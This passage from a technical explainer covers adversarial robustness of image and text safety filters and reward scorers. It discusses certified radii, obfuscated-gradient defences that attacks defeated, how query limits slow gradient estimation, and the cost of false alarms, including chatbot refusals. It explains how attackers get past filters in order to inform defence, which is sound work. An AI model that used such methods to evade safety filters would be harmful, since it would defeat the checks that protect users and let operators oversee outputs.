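With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. Qu and colleagues' attacks on image filters changed each colour value by up to 0.01. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image by 0.01 gives a total length of $0.01\sqrt{150{,}528}=3.88$, about twelve times the radius. The certificate doesn't cover a change that large, but the change wouldn't necessarily fool the filter.

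More noise gives larger radii but makes the image harder to recognise. The table shows results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Since nobody can compute $p$ exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds. Even if all the copies are classified the same way, the estimate supports a radius of only about $3.81\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma=1$, this radius is just short of 3.88.

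Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images. A filter would have to block or pass those images, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can deliberately make the classifier abstain.

The guarantee also covers only a round region of small changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that give guarantees for regions of other shapes. A crop or a new background would still usually fall far outside those regions.

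There is no obvious way to add a little Gaussian noise to a word. A guarantee could instead require the scorer's verdict to stay the same when at most a few words change, but removing "never" from "never mix bleach with ammonia" turns it into dangerous advice. A paraphrase can also change nearly every word and keep the meaning. A useful guarantee for text would have to cover changes that preserve meaning, which are much harder to define than a distance between pixels.

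### Hidden gradients and limited access

Some defences appear robust only because they give an attack no useful gradient. Qu and colleagues' PerspectiveVision may be one example. Suppose a filter rounds its score $x_1+3x_2$ to the nearest whole number. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started and finds no failures. Yet lowering $x_2$ by a third lowers the score by 1, just as it would without rounding.

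*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to attackers. Some included steps with no meaningful slope, and some altered the image at random, which made any single gradient unreliable. Others passed the gradient through so many repeated computations that it vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around these obstacles and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within each defence's original limits on changes to the image.

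They also list signs that a test has missed a defence's weaknesses. One-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the weights may beat attacks with it, or random guessing may find failures that a gradient search misses. Another sign is that an attack fails even when it can change the image without limit, since it could then replace the whole picture.

Adversarial training did not depend on hidden gradients. The network Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 47% accuracy in the new evaluation, close to the 46% they had reported. Hiding a gradient would also do little against best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, which use only the scorer's ratings.

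Limiting access to a filter is more useful than hiding its gradient, if the operator treats it as a way to gain time. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account would take about five months to make the 150,528 queries needed to estimate one gradient. An attacker can use many accounts or a more efficient search, but repeated attempts leave a record the operator can act on. The benefit is much smaller if the filter never changes, as in Anthropic's public test.

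### The cost in accuracy and false alarms

For a harm filter, pessimism means blocking an output if any scorer in the ensemble flags it. Suppose each of five filters misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If all their errors are independent, the ensemble misses only one harmful output in 100,000 but flags 9.6% of harmless ones. If half of each filter's misses are outputs that fool all five, the ensemble misses 5% of harmful outputs and can still flag 9.6% of harmless ones.

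A scorer can gain some robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. Bukharin and colleagues' scorer even became slightly more accurate on RewardBench. In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell steeply only in the range they call "excessive robustness", where training also flattens the slopes that separate one class from another. Randomised smoothing at $\sigma=1$ causes a similar loss of accuracy because the noise hides real differences between images as well as adversarial ones.

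Developers can't decide how robust to make a scorer from an accuracy test alone. The retrained preference scorer from 2026 was as accurate as its predecessor and just as easy to exploit. Developers also need to run a new search for exploits against the finished scorer and count its false alarms on ordinary data, since added robustness can increase them. Croce and colleagues' robust encoder, for example, raised more false alarms than ordinary CLIP. Staged text filters can reduce this trade-off by rechecking suspicious exchanges.

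The same false alarm also does more harm in some uses than in others. When a pessimistic score underrates a good image during steering, the generator can usually produce another, as with Ziegler and colleagues' story filter, but a false alarm in a chatbot leaves the user with a refusal. In design problems, pessimism may steer the search away from the unusual candidate the designer was hoping to find.
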